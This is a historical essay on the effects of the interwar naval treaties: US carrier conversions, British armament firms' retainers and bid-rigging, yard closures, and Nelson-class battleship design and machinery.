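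The rest of the exercise went badly for both carriers. Battleships found Saratoga in foggy weather soon after the launch and "sank" her, and a submarine then sank her again. The day before, the attackers' battleships had come out of a squall close to Lexington while she was launching aircraft. The navy historians think she should have counted as sunk too, but the umpires wanted to keep her in the exercise and only reduced her speed. Saratoga also sank a cruiser with her 8-inch guns, and the two carriers later fired on each other from about nine miles away.

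Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, complained that the carriers had been in too much danger. Pratt thought that even losing Saratoga would have been worth it for such a decisive result. A U.S. Naval Institute history blog quotes an officer on Reeves's own staff, who recalled the raid many years later as the first step towards the carrier task forces of the Pacific war. His verdict may be a little generous. The exercise showed that a fast carrier could strike far from the battle fleet, but not that she would survive doing so. Saratoga had so few escorts partly because fuel was expensive.

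Some of the most important lessons came from Langley rather than the converted warships. While commanding Aircraft Squadrons from Langley in the 1920s, Reeves worked out how to fit more aircraft on deck and launch and land them faster. His methods became the basis for all American carrier operations. Langley's scouting flights in the 1925 exercises also impressed observers enough that they recommended finishing Lexington and Saratoga sooner.

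### Did the treaty create the carrier?

Somogyi and Blanton argue that the treaty contributed significantly to the rise of the carrier because it left navies with unused carrier allowances and spare hulls. But navies had begun building carriers before the treaty. Britain had completed Argus in 1918. When the conference opened, it was building Hermes, designed as a carrier from the start, and converting Eagle, which had begun as a battleship for Chile. It was also rebuilding Furious, a near-sister of Courageous. Japan was building the small carrier Hōshō, and the Americans had been working on Langley since March 1920. The treaty classed all carriers existing or under construction in November 1921 as experimental and let navies replace them at any age. Somogyi and Blanton write that Britain converted Eagle to meet the treaty's requirements, but this cannot be right, since they also list her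 among the carriers already in service or under construction.

The American navy wanted a large carrier, and had a fairly good idea of how to design it, before there was any treaty. In February 1921 it began designing an entirely new carrier of 39,000 tons, and it put the plans aside only that November. The conversion drawn up in February 1922 came to 38,830 tons, according to Shipscribe, a website on American warship designs. MacDonald writes that much of the work on the abandoned design went into the conversion.

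Congress probably would not have paid for a large carrier in 1921, on top of fifteen unfinished capital ships. In 1927 the General Board proposed building a carrier of 13,800 tons, almost three times smaller, every year for five years. The president approved, but Congress authorised only one, in February 1929, and the navy failed for years to get the others. Without the treaty, the United States would most likely have completed some of its battlecruisers and made do with Langley for several more years. Its first big carrier would then have come later and might well have been smaller. This is a guess, but the treaty probably sped up American carrier building by turning money already spent on battlecruisers into a reason to finish them as carriers.

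The same may be true of Japan, which had put its money into the eight-eight fleet. The argument is weakest for Britain, which had started converting Furious without any treaty incentive and could easily have done the same with her two near-sisters.

Having the hulls also did not guarantee that a navy would use them well. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) compares the American and British navies and finds that carrier aviation succeeded in the American navy and did rather less well in the British. Both had the same carrier allowance and the same right to two conversions, so something else must explain the difference, for example what officers like Reeves did with the ships.

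The conversions were slow to influence the next American carriers. MacDonald notes in *Carriers from the Keel* that the General Board had settled on the concept for the 13,800-ton Ranger before Lexington and Saratoga entered service. Ranger's size owed more to the tonnage allowance than to the conversions. The two big ships had used 66,000 tons of the allowance on paper, and the remaining 69,000 divided evenly into five ships of 13,800. Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, also believed that several small carriers could operate more aircraft than a few large ones.

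Officers from Lexington and Saratoga commented on the plans for Ranger. They wanted another lift near the stern, because it was hard to send a plane below when the deck was full. They also wanted the workshops farther forward, because precise work at the stern, even cutting a screw thread, was impossible at 22 knots or more. The navy dropped both changes after the lowest bid from shipbuilders came in more than $2 million over budget. Ranger did get a small island, although the original plan was for a completely clear deck.

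The experience shows more clearly in Yorktown and Enterprise, which joined the fleet in 1937 and 1938. Before Ranger was launched, the General Board had decided that a carrier needed at least 20,000 tons to be effective. A memorandum of May 1931 asked for a speed of 32.5 knots, better protection against torpedoes and bombs, four fast lifts and a hangar used only for aircraft. It also suggested two take-off decks, so the navy had not yet fully absorbed the lessons of the Japanese experiment. The new ships were nearly as fast as Lexington on little more than half the tonnage.

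By this stage the treaty was also restricting carriers. The navy had to build its next one, Wasp, within the remaining tonnage allowance, so at 14,700 tons she was smaller than it would have liked. It also wanted to replace the worn-out Langley but had no tonnage left for a new ship. Congress authorised another carrier, Hornet, in May 1938, more than a year after the limit on total tonnage had expired.

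## British arms firms and shipyards under the halt, 1922–1935

Britain did its carrier conversions in the navy's own dockyards, so the private warship builders depended on orders for new ships, and the Admiralty placed few. Between the signing of the Washington treaty and the Japanese invasion of Manchuria in September 1931, British yards laid down two capital ships, Nelson at Armstrong-Whitworth on the Tyne and Rodney at Cammell Laird in Birkenhead. They also laid down nineteen cruisers, according to Miller, but private firms got only nine. John Brown and Fairfield had two each, and Vickers, Palmers, Cammell Laird, Beardmore and Hawthorn Leslie had one each.

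A cruiser cost between £1.25 million and £1.75 million, about a fifth of the price of Hood, the navy's largest ship, which John Brown had finished in 1920. Apart from cruisers, the private yards relied mostly on orders for destroyers and submarines, and Vickers built twelve of the fifteen submarines. British yards launched less than 20,000 tons of naval ships a year between 1920 and the start of rearmament in 1936, compared with 135,000 tons a year in the five years before the First World War.

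The Admiralty gave ten cruisers to its own dockyards because it had to pay for their staff and upkeep whether or not they were building anything. In 1925 the Cabinet agreed to seven new cruisers on condition that the navy saved money elsewhere, and the Admiralty placed only three of them with private yards. This made financial sense, but the dockyards could not build a modern battleship, and the private yards that could were left to compete for the remaining cruisers.

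Merchant work did not fill the gap. The price of a typical cargo ship fell from over £250,000 in 1920 to under £60,000 by 1926, but this attracted hardly any new orders because shipping lines already had young fleets. By the end of 1923, almost a third of shipyard workers were unemployed. Foreign navies also offered little work, since most of those that could afford large warships had their own builders.

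### Armour after Nelson and Rodney

Armour sales at John Brown's Sheffield works had already become erratic during the war, which was fought mainly on land. They fell from £905,000 in 1914–15 to £44,000 in 1917–18. Corker's figures below cover the years after the cancellation of the four battlecruisers.

| Year | Armour sales | Tons made | Average price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | £56,000 | 283 | £198 |
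| 1922–23 | £115,000 | 841 | £137 |
| 1923–24 | £65,000 | 477 | £136 |
| 1924–25 | £257,000 | 1,836 | £140 |
| 1925–26 | £437,000 | 2,334 | £187 |
| 1926–27 | £81,000 | 478 | £169 |
| 1927–28 | £88,000 | 466 | £189 |
| 1928–29 | £43,000 | 162 | £265 |
| 1929–30 | £1,000 | 3 | £333 |

The peak in the middle came from armour for Nelson and Rodney. Even then the works made less than half of the 5,000 tons a year that its managers had planned for in 1920, and in September 1925, halfway through its best year, it shut all its armour treatment shops for the month. In 1926 the company paid no dividend, for the first time in fifty years. In 1929–30 it made three tons of armour. Lord Aberconway, the chairman, told shareholders in 1930 that such costly and efficient plant had value only as long as it had work to do.

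Cammell Laird's armour output also fell, from 7,412 tons in 1914 to 3,003 in 1925 and 137 in 1928. Its chairman, Hichens, recalled in 1929 that the firm used to consider its armour shops empty if they handled less than about 6,000 tons a year.

Despite the halt, armour was one of the better parts of Cammell Laird's business. The armour department lost money every year from 1918 to 1921 but made a profit every year from 1922 to 1927, while the company as a whole made losses from 1925. In 1925 armour earned £114,000 on sales of £495,000. The navy was evidently paying a decent price for armour, but one pair of battleships did not provide enough work to keep five armour makers busy for a decade.

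### Paying firms to stay ready

The Admiralty tried several ways to preserve specialised plant. In 1924 it asked for an extra £5 million to provide work for the yards and relieve unemployment, but the Treasury cut the sum by two-thirds and refused to renew it. Smaller retainers for particular products lasted longer.

The first was for armour-piercing shells, which had to pierce thick armour before exploding. By 1922 only two firms, Hadfields and Firth, both in Sheffield, could still make the largest ones. Hadfields had spent about £500,000 on its shell plant and said none of it could be used for commercial work. In March 1922, a month after the treaty was signed, the Admiralty met the two firms and agreed terms to last until the end of 1925. Corker suspects the agreement was only verbal, because he found letters mentioning it but no signed copy.

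Hadfields was to get five-eighths of the navy's orders and Firth three-eighths. In return, each had to keep enough plant to make a minimum number of shells a week and enough trained men to work double shifts. Hadfields had to be able to make 250 shells a week of 15- or 16-inch calibre, or 500 of 8-inch. Firth had to be able to make 150 of the largest size or 350 of 8-inch. The terms set separate figures for smaller shells.

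The Admiralty renewed the agreement in January 1926 for five years, and this time wanted its inspectors to have free access to the shops where the firms hardened their shells. Both firms disliked this but gave in. Augustus Clerke, a director of Hadfields, later said they had accepted the renewed terms for lack of anything better.

Shell orders held up much better than armour orders. The government bought £380,000 of shells from Hadfields in 1927, more than in any other year of the decade, and £201,000 from Firth. The navy still needed shells for its existing battleships, and the treaty did not limit ammunition. But by 1930 orders had fallen sharply, to £113,000 for Hadfields and £37,000 for Firth.

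Those orders used only a fraction of the plant that the agreement preserved. In 1920–21 Hadfields had charged the American navy £378,000 for parts for 3,500 16-inch shells, or about £108 a shell. At that price, its British orders for 1930 would have paid for a little over 1,000 large shells, roughly a month's work at the weekly rate it had promised to maintain. The comparison is rough because prices had changed and the Royal Navy also bought smaller shells.

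Hadfields replaced some of its lost British orders with work for Japan. In 1924 it signed a contract to supply the Japanese navy with armour-piercing shells worth about £50,000 a year until 1930. The Japanese also obtained a licence to use the company's patents and the right to send a few students to train in Sheffield before working at the naval arsenal at Kure. Clerke told the Admiralty that Hadfields had been reluctant to train them but badly needed the work, because the Royal Navy's reduced orders were not enough to maintain its employees' skill. Although the Admiralty thought Japan its most likely next enemy, it agreed because the contract reduced its own burden of keeping the plant going.

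### The armour agreement of 1925

The armour makers got their retainer three years after the shell makers. Admiral Ernle Chatfield became Controller of the Navy, responsible for its ships and equipment, in 1925. That year he told an audience in Sheffield that it would be a bad day for the Empire if the plant and its skilled men were allowed to decay. Under the agreement he arranged, the firms promised to keep enough plant and skilled staff to make a set quantity of armour each year, and to be available for experimental work. The Admiralty promised to buy armour only from them, as long as price, quality and delivery were satisfactory.

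Corker gives the payments for 1925 as £86,000 each to Vickers and Armstrong-Whitworth, £49,078 to John Brown and £41,365 to Cammell Laird. He gives no figure for Beardmore, the fifth armour maker. The four payments total about £262,000, less than 0.5 per cent of the navy's spending that year.

Miller describes the arrangement as a higher price for small orders. It was meant to let the firms add an amount to their bids for what the Admiralty called "dead charges for plant not fully used but kept in being". Chatfield kept the scheme quiet. He told the government's own supply planners about it only after he had settled it with the firms, and then only in guarded terms. The Auditor-General found out the next year, and the Treasury protested at once.

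In March 1927 Arthur Ponsonby, a Labour member of Parliament, asked about the cost of helping to maintain five armour plants that the country did not then need. William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the navy minister), replied that Ponsonby was mistaken. He said the Admiralty was "only paying for armour actually ordered", at a reasonable rate for such small quantities, and that the country should be congratulated on keeping such important plant on these terms (Hansard, 1927).

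Bridgeman's answer was probably literally true. If the retainer was included in the price, the navy paid only for armour, but part of that money covered the upkeep of idle shops. John Brown's accounts fit this explanation. Its average price rose by a third between 1924–25 and 1925–26, although it was making more armour, which should have lowered the fixed cost per ton. A different mix of plates could also have raised the average price.

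A retainer of this kind disappears when there are no orders to attach it to. In 1929 the Admiralty ordered no armour but still paid £60,000, and Miller writes that the scheme then collapsed. But Corker says that the agreement was renewed every year into the 1930s. They could both be right if the Admiralty kept its promise to buy only from these firms but stopped paying for idle plant, though this is a guess.

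The Admiralty had a less formal arrangement for heavy guns, dividing the small amount of forging work among Vickers, Armstrong-Whitworth and Beardmore in proportion to their size so that all three stayed in practice.

### Skills without orders

A retainer could keep a press in place and pay a few people who knew how to use it, but keeping good researchers working on armour was much harder when almost nobody was buying it.

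Sheffield's metallurgists had learned a great deal from research on armour and shells before 1918 about how nickel, chromium and other metals change the properties of steel. In the 1920s they used this knowledge in the same laboratories to develop steels that resisted heat and rust. In 1924 William Hatfield, who ran the laboratory shared by John Brown and Firth, developed a stainless steel with 18% chromium and 8% nickel, which was sold as Staybrite. Captain Tolmie Tresidder, John Brown's armour expert and a director since 1891, turned to designing micrometers and instruments for measuring angles. Cammell Laird patented a way of adding carbon to steel, as armour makers did to harden the face of a plate, but the patent did not mention armour.

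This was good for Sheffield, and arms makers still used some of the knowledge. In 1930 Robert Hadfield, the chairman of Hadfields, designed a new armour steel using alloys he had studied since the 1880s, but it was meant to protect tanks and stop rifle bullets. Making a battleship plate took more than the right alloy. Workers also had to harden the plate evenly across many tons of metal, and they could practise that only when someone ordered one.

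Hadfields and Firth, by contrast, kept improving their shells through the 1920s, mainly so that they would pierce armour when they struck it at an angle, which British shells had failed to do at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Corker sees this as a defensive decision to stay ahead in case demand returned. The firms also had regular orders, which let them test their ideas.

The men in charge of the Sheffield companies grew old in their posts. By 1928 John Brown's directors had served a combined 200 years on its board, and the firms often did not replace directors who died or retired. Corker calls this stagnation, though it kept people who remembered how the armour trade worked. Much of this knowledge, however, belonged to men near the end of their careers, such as Tresidder, who retired in 1930.

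The halt also interrupted the training of young workers. A boy apprenticed in a shipyard or armour works in 1922 would have been nearly thirty by the end of 1936, and unless he had worked on Nelson or Rodney, he would have had no chance to help build a new British battleship. He could learn a good deal about riveting, engines and wiring by working on cruisers, but little about thick armour or big turrets. Even a firm that kept its best older men might therefore have nobody ready to replace them. The Admiralty's agreement on shells included a requirement for trained men, but neither it nor the armour agreement helped the shipyards, which had to lay off workers whenever they finished a ship and had no other due to start.

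According to the historian Davenport-Hines, whom Corker quotes, the officials who bought arms worried most about the scattering of research and production specialists and the loss of their firms' records and traditions.

### Mergers and failures

The Coventry Ordnance Works was the first important arms maker to close. John Brown, Cammell Laird and Fairfield had owned it jointly and used it to compete with Vickers and Armstrong-Whitworth in guns and heavy gun mountings. In January 1919, almost three years before the Washington conference, the prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Hichens that the government would no longer need the works. By then it had become part of the new English Electric Company, which gave up making arms. The works closed in 1922 and went into liquidation in 1925.

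Other firms tried products besides warships and arms. By 1925 Beardmore was building cars, motorcycles, diesel engines, locomotives and aircraft. Armstrong-Whitworth also built locomotives, and Cammell Laird did fairly well with railway carriages. John Brown and Fairfield mostly kept to ships. The new products helped but could not fill forges, engine shops and slipways designed for the largest warships. Beardmore was already losing a lot of money by 1924.

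Armstrong-Whitworth paid no dividends from 1925, and in 1927 its arms business merged with Vickers's, with Vickers taking most of the seats on the new board. Corker cites a historian who describes both firms as bankrupt by 1926, but Miller points out that Vickers never made less than £400,000 a year after the war. Vickers was certainly the healthier of the two. The merger probably saved Armstrong-Whitworth's arms works from a worse fate, but it left the navy with a single supplier of large turrets.

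The steelmakers combined soon afterwards. In 1929 Cammell Laird, Vickers and Vickers-Armstrong merged their steelworks into the English Steel Corporation. At the end of 1930 Firth took over John Brown's steelmaking to form Firth-Brown, while John Brown continued to build ships and owned the new company's shares. These mergers reduced Sheffield's arms makers from five to three. They made it easier to share the few orders available and to close duplicate shops, which helps in a slump but leaves less capacity to expand from afterwards.

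Vickers, once a large shareholder in Beardmore, sold its 845,000 shares in 1926 for £75,000, less than two shillings each. Beardmore collapsed in 1930 and the Bank of England took it over. The firm's shipyard closed, but its engine, armour and gun works survived on a small scale. Palmers, a Tyne shipbuilder that had built one of the nine cruisers from private yards, failed in 1933, and Vickers-Armstrong bought part of it.

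### The warship builders' ring

The remaining shipbuilders also agreed to stop undercutting each other. In 1926 fifteen firms formed a secret group called the Warshipbuilders' Committee and drew lots to decide whose turn it was to win each destroyer order. When the navy asked for bids, the firm whose turn it was bid about 10% above its costs, and the others let it win.

The scheme brought the firms little profit at first. Fairfield still lost £1,375 on one order, and John Brown lost almost £10,000 on two destroyers. About four years later, John Brown earned £87,000 on two F-class destroyers. Miller reckons that Admiralty work rarely brought the firms more than a few per cent profit before 1931, though merchant ships brought them even less.

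In 1930 the group learned that the Admiralty was going to invite Harland and Wolff of Belfast to bid for cruisers. It admitted the firm and started a second rota for cruisers, aircraft carriers and other large vessels. Members began to use code names for the firms in their letters, such as CESEVN for John Brown and DETU for Yarrow. Somebody wrote the real names beside the codes on several of the papers.

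Miller reconstructs the method from a contract for new engines for Warspite, a First World War battleship. Eight firms worked out honest estimates and shared them. The estimates averaged about £407,900. The group added 10% and rounded the result to £448,700, which the engine builder Parsons bid, and the other seven firms bid more. John Brown had the lowest estimate, £387,600, but bid £459,000. In a handwritten note, the losers were told to "add hundreds" to their figures, presumably because too many round numbers would have looked suspicious.

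Parsons stood to make nearly 11% on its own estimate. John Brown could have done the same job for about £426,000, its own cost plus 10%, so in this case the arrangement cost the navy roughly £22,000, or 5% of the price. The method rewarded efficiency to some extent, because a firm with high costs would earn less than 10% when its turn came. Cammell Laird, whose estimate was £460,800, would have made a loss at the agreed price.

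Historians disagree about how much the Admiralty knew. Peebles and Anthony Slaven, another historian of shipbuilding, think the Admiralty helped the firms set up the destroyer rota, while Lewis Johnman and Hugh Murphy think it knew nothing until the firms had to admit the group's existence to a royal commission in 1935. Miller suspects that Chatfield was involved in the first rota and that the navy knew very little about what followed. This is plausible, since Chatfield had arranged the armour payments with some of the same firms, but it is an inference. Most of the surviving records are fire-damaged papers from a single Clyde shipbuilder, Scott, and Miller found no trace of the group in Vickers's files.

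The ring was in effect another retainer, without a contract. It spread the available work across all the specialist yards and stopped the strongest from driving out the rest, as the Admiralty wanted. It required only that each firm wait its turn. The navy did not know it was paying this retainer, so it could not attach conditions such as the weekly output and trained men specified in the shell agreement.

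### Buying yards in order to close them

Sharing work did not solve the problem of too many slipways. Britain had about 200 more after the war than in 1913. In February 1930 the shipbuilders formed a company, National Shipbuilders Security, to buy surplus yards and close them permanently. Forty-six of the largest firms backed it, including almost all the warship builders. Its chairman was Sir James Lithgow, a shipbuilder from Port Glasgow.

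Owners decided whether to offer a yard for sale. The company stripped and demolished each yard it bought, then placed a legal condition on the site banning shipbuilding there, usually for forty years, to stop yards from reopening as soon as trade improved. Lithgow believed he needed about £2 million and had discussed it with Montagu Norman, the Governor of the Bank of England, but the company started with only £100,000 from selling shares to its members. Its first major purchase cost £209,000.

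It also collected 1% of the price of members' contracts. The warship builders added this to their bids and spread it over the hull, engines and other items so that it would not appear as a separate charge. The Admiralty therefore unknowingly helped pay to close British shipyards.

The closures mostly affected merchant yards, and hulls were not one of the navy's bottlenecks. But the scheme paid owners to give up capacity permanently, rather than to keep it available as a retainer would have. Closures depended on whether owners wanted to sell, not on whether the country might need the yards in a war. Closed yards also stopped employing and training workers who would be useful to any builder when orders returned.

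### The 1933 survey

The government knew little about how much shipbuilding and arms-making capacity was left. The Principal Supply Officers Committee, which planned war supplies, had existed since 1924 but produced its first estimate of wartime needs for materials only in 1929. It titled the document "A Rough Estimate", and the shipbuilding section covered only the largest yards. The committee took up the question seriously after Japan invaded Manchuria and the government dropped the Ten Year Rule in 1932.

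In March 1933 it reported on what had happened to twelve companies that had been in the arms business in 1914.

| Company in 1914 | Position in 1933 |
|---|---|
| Vickers | The only firm left that could take large orders of all kinds |
| Armstrong-Whitworth | Absorbed by Vickers |
| Beardmore | A nucleus, with small orders for naval guns |
| Cammell Laird | Vastly reduced capacity |
| John Brown | No longer made gun forgings |
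| Firth | Small orders for shells only |
| Hadfields | Small orders for shells only |
| Projectile Company | Practically no orders |
| Birmingham Small Arms | No arms work |
| Coventry Ordnance Works | Out of business |
| Darlington Forge | Out of business |
| London Small Arms | Out of business |

Some entries in this grim list describe what a firm could make, and others only what it had orders for. Hadfields, for example, had small orders in 1933, but for most of the previous decade it had been under contract to keep a plant that could make 250 of the largest shells a week. The comparison with 1914 is also harsh, because Britain was then at the height of a naval race with Germany, and nobody expected to need that much capacity in peacetime.

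Edward Packard, in a 2009 thesis that Miller discusses, argues that the industry's ability to make weapons suffered much less than historians have usually supposed. Miller considers the thesis valuable but thinks that studies of the subject, including Packard's, rely too much on Vickers. Vickers was the only company on the list that could still do everything. A historian who looks mainly at Vickers will therefore see a damaged industry that survived and miss something closer to a collapse among the other eleven companies. The navy's greatest worry was probably its heavy dependence on one company, which could build only a limited number of turrets at a time.

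Late in 1933 the committee asked three industrialists to advise it in secret on how to organise supply for a war, which was new in peacetime. They were Lithgow, the engineering magnate Lord Weir and the Sheffield steelmaker Sir Arthur Balfour. Miller thinks that Weir and Lithgow gave honest and thoughtful advice but also used what they learned to build up their own businesses cheaply. Lithgow was still running the scheme to close surplus shipyards when he began advising the government on the industrial capacity it would need in a war. He later bought Beardmore, one of the last three makers of armour, and the Fairfield shipyard.

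## Ship design without new battleships, 1922–1935

Warship designers cost far less to keep than armour works, but the Admiralty cut design staff too. Engineer Vice-Admiral John Kingcome recalled in *Marine Engineering in the Royal Navy* (1949) that by 1922 the Admiralty had drastically reduced the staff of its Engineer-in-Chief, who was responsible for ships' machinery. During the halt, British designers worked on two new battleships, many sketch designs, the rebuilding of old ships, and a steady series of cruisers and destroyers.

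### Cutting the G3 to 35,000 tons

Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate at Washington, asked in December 1921 to build two of the G3 battlecruisers that Britain had just ordered. Hughes refused because ships of that size would have upset the balance between the two fleets. Balfour settled for two ships of 35,000 tons, Nelson and Rodney, and agreed to scrap four older battleships in exchange, according to Navy General Board.

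The designers kept the G3's guns and most of its armour. The figures below come mainly from Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson*, and the turret weights come from NavWeaps.

| | G3 | Nelson |
|---|---|---|
| Main guns | Nine 16-inch | Nine 16-inch |
| Speed, knots | 32 | 23 |
| Side armour over magazines, inches | 14 | 14 |
| Side armour over machinery, inches | 12 | 13 |
| Deck armour over magazines, inches | 8 | 6.75 |
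| Deck armour over machinery, inches | 4 | 4.75 |
| Weight of each turret, tons | 1,830–1,900 | 1,464–1,485 |

Nelson was in practice about 10,000 tons lighter than the G3. Giving up nine knots allowed much smaller engines. The G3 already had all three turrets in front of the engines, with the bridge between the second and third, but Nelson's designers moved the bridge behind all three. This brought the magazines as close together as possible, so the thickest armour had to cover only a short stretch of the ship.

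British designers had never before worked to a fixed limit on displacement. Any weight they left unused below the 35,000-ton limit meant a less powerful ship, so they had to pay close attention to details that earlier designers had neglected. They made the hull one deck taller, because a deeper hull resists bending better and can have thinner plates. They used stronger steel, aluminium lockers and shelves, and a deck of Douglas fir instead of teak. They also filled a space along the sides with water to absorb the force of a torpedo explosion. The water weighed 2,870 tons, and the British argued that it did not count towards the treaty limit. They tried to hide this from the other powers, but most of them noticed.

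The designers saved more weight than they needed to. Nelson was 1,500 tons under the limit and Rodney 1,100, or 3 to 4% of the allowance. The designers could calculate the weight of every plate in advance, but these were their first ships under the new rules, and they could not check their estimates until the ships were finished. By then the fir decks and flimsy fittings were already installed. When Rodney fired at the German battleship Bismarck in 1941, the blast ripped up her deck and threw some of the fittings around the cabins. NavWeaps adds that none of this damage reduced her fighting efficiency.

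The guns disappointed the navy for a reason that had little to do with the treaty. According to another NavWeaps page, the Director of Naval Ordnance adopted a theory, after inadequate firing trials, that a light, very fast shell would pierce armour better when it struck at an angle. The theory was wrong. The new guns were only slightly better at piercing armour than the older 15-inch guns, they were much less accurate, and their barrels wore out faster. The navy partly solved the problem by firing the shells at a lower velocity, but it could not afford the heavier shells that the guns needed. The treaty did not limit firing trials, so designers could have found this mistake without building a ship.

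### Twelve years of trouble with a turret

Nelson and Rodney were the first British battleships with three guns in each turret. The mountings had to be light, but they also had elaborate safety gear, because flash from burning charges had reached the magazines of British ships at Jutland in 1916.

Each shell lay flat in the shell room until a rammer pushed it onto a pivoting tray, which passed it to a carriage running around the base of the turret. The carriage tipped the shell upright, locked itself to the turret so that the two would turn together, and pushed the shell into a revolving drum. The drum carried it round to the bottom of the hoist, which lifted it to the gun. More than thirty mechanical interlocks prevented the crew from performing these steps in the wrong order.

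In the G3 design each gun had its own shell carriage. To save weight, Nelson's designers linked the carriages, so all three guns had to load at the same time, which made loading considerably slower. They replaced brass pipes with steel ones, which seem to have leaked more often. They also cut 18 inches from the diameter of the circular track on which the turret turned.

The first problem came in July 1927, when the navy found that the edge of the track was cutting into the turret's rollers. The designers had already allowed for an extra set of vertical rollers, and fitting them solved the problem. By October 1929 a turret crew with two years' experience could fire 33 rounds in a row without a fault, according to the reference article *Nelson-class battleship*. This was good, but it was only eleven rounds per gun if all three guns took part.

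Over the next few years the navy replaced the cables that carried electricity into the turret, the rammers on the pivoting trays, and the gear that moved shells sideways into line with the guns. A senior technician named Waterson suggested the last of these changes, and the crews called it "Waterson's Mod". The navy did not test Nelson's turrets with prolonged firing until May 1934, almost seven years after the ship entered service. Each gun fired 16 rounds. That December, experts met aboard to discuss the breakdowns.

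In July 1935 inspectors found cracks in both ships' gun slides, which held the guns as they recoiled. The drives that turned the revolving drums also kept breaking. In 1936 the navy disconnected them and added three men to the crew of each turret to turn the drums by hand. A list from 1938 shows fifteen further modifications, four of them still under consideration.

Some of these faults appeared only after years of use, and more careful design would not have revealed them all. But the navy could have carried out a long firing test in 1928 without new battleships. The halt in building made the delay more harmful. If Britain had kept building, the designers of the next class would have needed answers quickly and could have built the improvements into new turrets. Instead, sailors and dockyards patched the same six turrets for more than a decade. Designers eventually applied the lesson about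 weight. The turrets designed in 1939 for the Lion class, which Britain never completed, were heavier than Nelson's although they had slightly less armour.

### Battleships on paper

The Admiralty kept sketching battleships throughout the building holiday. In 1928 it prepared a series of studies numbered 12A to 12L. According to *Royal Navy Interwar Capital Ships*, a discussion on a warship-drawing forum, the studies were meant to find out whether Britain could get an adequate battleship if a new treaty reduced the size limit, and to prepare for 1931, when the original holiday was due to end. The National Archives catalogue lists an Admiralty policy file from 1928–29, *Battleship design and armaments*.

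A new round of studies began in 1933. The file described in the National Maritime Museum's *Ships Cover for new battleship designs* runs from June of that year to June 1941, continuing into the rearmament programme and the King George V class. Naval Gazing calls the first requirements of 1933 "curiously retrograde". The navy asked for four two-gun turrets and a speed of only 23 knots, enough to keep up with its existing battleships. It specified 12-inch guns because British diplomats hoped to persuade other countries to accept that limit. Yet the armour had to withstand 16-inch shells, and people at the time thought the resulting design was badly unbalanced. Some sketches were as small as 25,000 tons, with armour that could stop only 12-inch shells.

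Much of this work was preparation for negotiations. It kept designers in practice at balancing guns, armour and speed, and it gave diplomats a good idea of what ships would have to give up under a lower limit. The navy learned much less from it about what kind of ship it would need in a war, because the design requirements depended on what other governments might sign.

American designers tried to copy Nelson's arrangement in paper studies and found that under their own rules it saved no weight. The American navy wanted armour along at least 60% of the waterline, so that a ship would stay afloat and upright even if shells riddled her unarmoured ends. The British had accepted a much shorter armoured section, although their own calculations showed that Nelson would have practically no stability left if everything outside her armour was full of holes and the spaces beside it flooded. They considered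 such damage so unlikely in a long-range battle that the risk was worth taking.

Without building a ship, the two navies could see that Nelson's layout was efficient only if one accepted a particular view of how battles would go. This was useful, but neither could determine from designs alone which view was right.

The treaties limited ships and guns but not torpedoes, mines or aircraft, and this affected all these studies. In *Uncontrolled weapons and warships of limited displacement*, Stanley Goodall, a senior British naval constructor, found that torpedo protection and guns for use against destroyers had taken up a steadily growing share of the displacement of capital ships launched since 1915. Within a fixed 35,000 tons, this left less and less weight for armour and heavy guns unless designers could save weight elsewhere.

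### Rebuilding the old fleet

The treaty let navies add as much as 3,000 tons to an old battleship to thicken her deck and fit bulges, hollow compartments along the sides that make a torpedo explode farther from the hull. With a few exceptions, mainly for France and Italy, they could not change the side armour or the number, size or general type of the main guns.

The United States raised the maximum elevation of the guns in its Nevada class so they could fire farther. Britain objected that this broke the treaty. The dispute shows how much a navy could gain by modifying an existing mounting, but such changes gave nobody practice in designing a new one.

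Japan began rebuilding its four Kongō-class battlecruisers in 1924, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. The navy strengthened their decks and underwater protection but left the propulsion system unchanged, so the ships became slower. Three were still in active service in 1931, when the navy reclassified them as battleships. The fourth, Hiei, became a training ship under the London treaty, with some of her guns and armour removed.

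At London the powers informally agreed to allow more extensive rebuilding. Japan then began rebuilding two old battleships, Fusō and Yamashiro, and finished them in 1935. It went on to rebuild four more battleships and rebuilt the three active Kongōs a second time. Osprey Publishing doubts that this improved the ships' protection as much as the navy hoped, since adding armour to a design from about 1910 had limited effect. But the rebuilding kept many of Japan's naval architects working on real battleships for over ten years. They worked out how new weights would affect an existing hull, supervised the work, and saw the ship go back to sea.

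The battleships Britain rebuilt most thoroughly were of the Queen Elizabeth class, designed in about 1912. One was Warspite, whose new engines were the subject of the rigged bidding described earlier. By replacing the engines and boilers with ones about twenty years more advanced, the navy cut the weight of a ship's main machinery from 3,080 tons to 1,570. The new machinery took up a third less floor space and used a quarter less steam at full power.

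### Lighter engines

Machinery weight per horsepower is probably the clearest measure of what improved during the halt. Kingcome gives figures for large ships in horsepower per ton of engines and boilers. *I was looking at D.K. Brown's book* (2004), a blog post based on the work of a historian of British warship design, gives the same figures and adds several cruisers. The last column converts the figures to pounds per horsepower.

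| Ship | Date of design | Horsepower per ton | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, as built | About 1912 | 26 | 86 |
| Hood | 1916 | 34 | 66 |
| Kent (cruiser) | 1920s | 43.7 | 51 |
| Leander (cruiser) | About 1930 | 47.8 | 47 |
| Queen Elizabeth, as rebuilt | 1930s | 51 | 44 |
| King George V | Mid-1930s | 60 | 37 |

Engine weight per horsepower fell by 43% between Hood and King George V. Hood's 144,000-horsepower engines weighed about 4,200 tons. At the later ratio, they would have weighed about 2,400. A designer limited to 35,000 tons could use the roughly 1,800 tons saved for armour.

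This progress would have helped any battleship built after the halt, but it was not especially fast. Weight per horsepower had already fallen by almost a quarter in the four years between Queen Elizabeth and Hood, when the navy switched its big ships from coal to oil and gave them boilers with smaller tubes. Battleships were also catching up with smaller ships. Destroyers already had light machinery in the First World War, and Kingcome's figures for them rise only from 77 to 95 horsepower per ton.

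Kingcome thought progress would have been quicker with better places to test machinery on land. The navy and its suppliers had too few, so engineers had to try most new features in ships in service, one small step at a time in each year's building programme, and they had fewer chances to learn when fewer ships were built.

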